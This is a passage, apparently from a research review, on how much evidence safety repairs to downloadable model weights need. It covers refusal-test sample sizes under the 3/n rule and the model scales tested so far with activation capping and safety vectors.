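A developer should want more evidence for a fix to downloadable weights than for a fix to a hosted model, because it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. The most useful evidence would come from copies that other people had fine-tuned. The developer could predict the fix's effect on each copy before testing, and the share of correct predictions would show how far to trust the fix on untested copies.

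The tests would also need many prompts. If a repaired model refuses all n harmful requests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A perfect score on 100 requests is therefore compatible with a failure rate of 3%, or 30,000 harmful answers per million similar requests. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 requests without a failure.

The largest model in any of these repair experiments is Llama 3.3 70B, which Lu and colleagues repaired with activation capping. The largest model tested with safety vectors is a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters. Zhou and colleagues wanted to test the 405-billion-parameter Llama but lacked the resources to do so. Many of the strongest open models now have more than 70 billion parameters, use mixtures of experts and reason before they answer. Lu and colleagues tested no mixture-of-experts or reasoning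 models and list both as future work.
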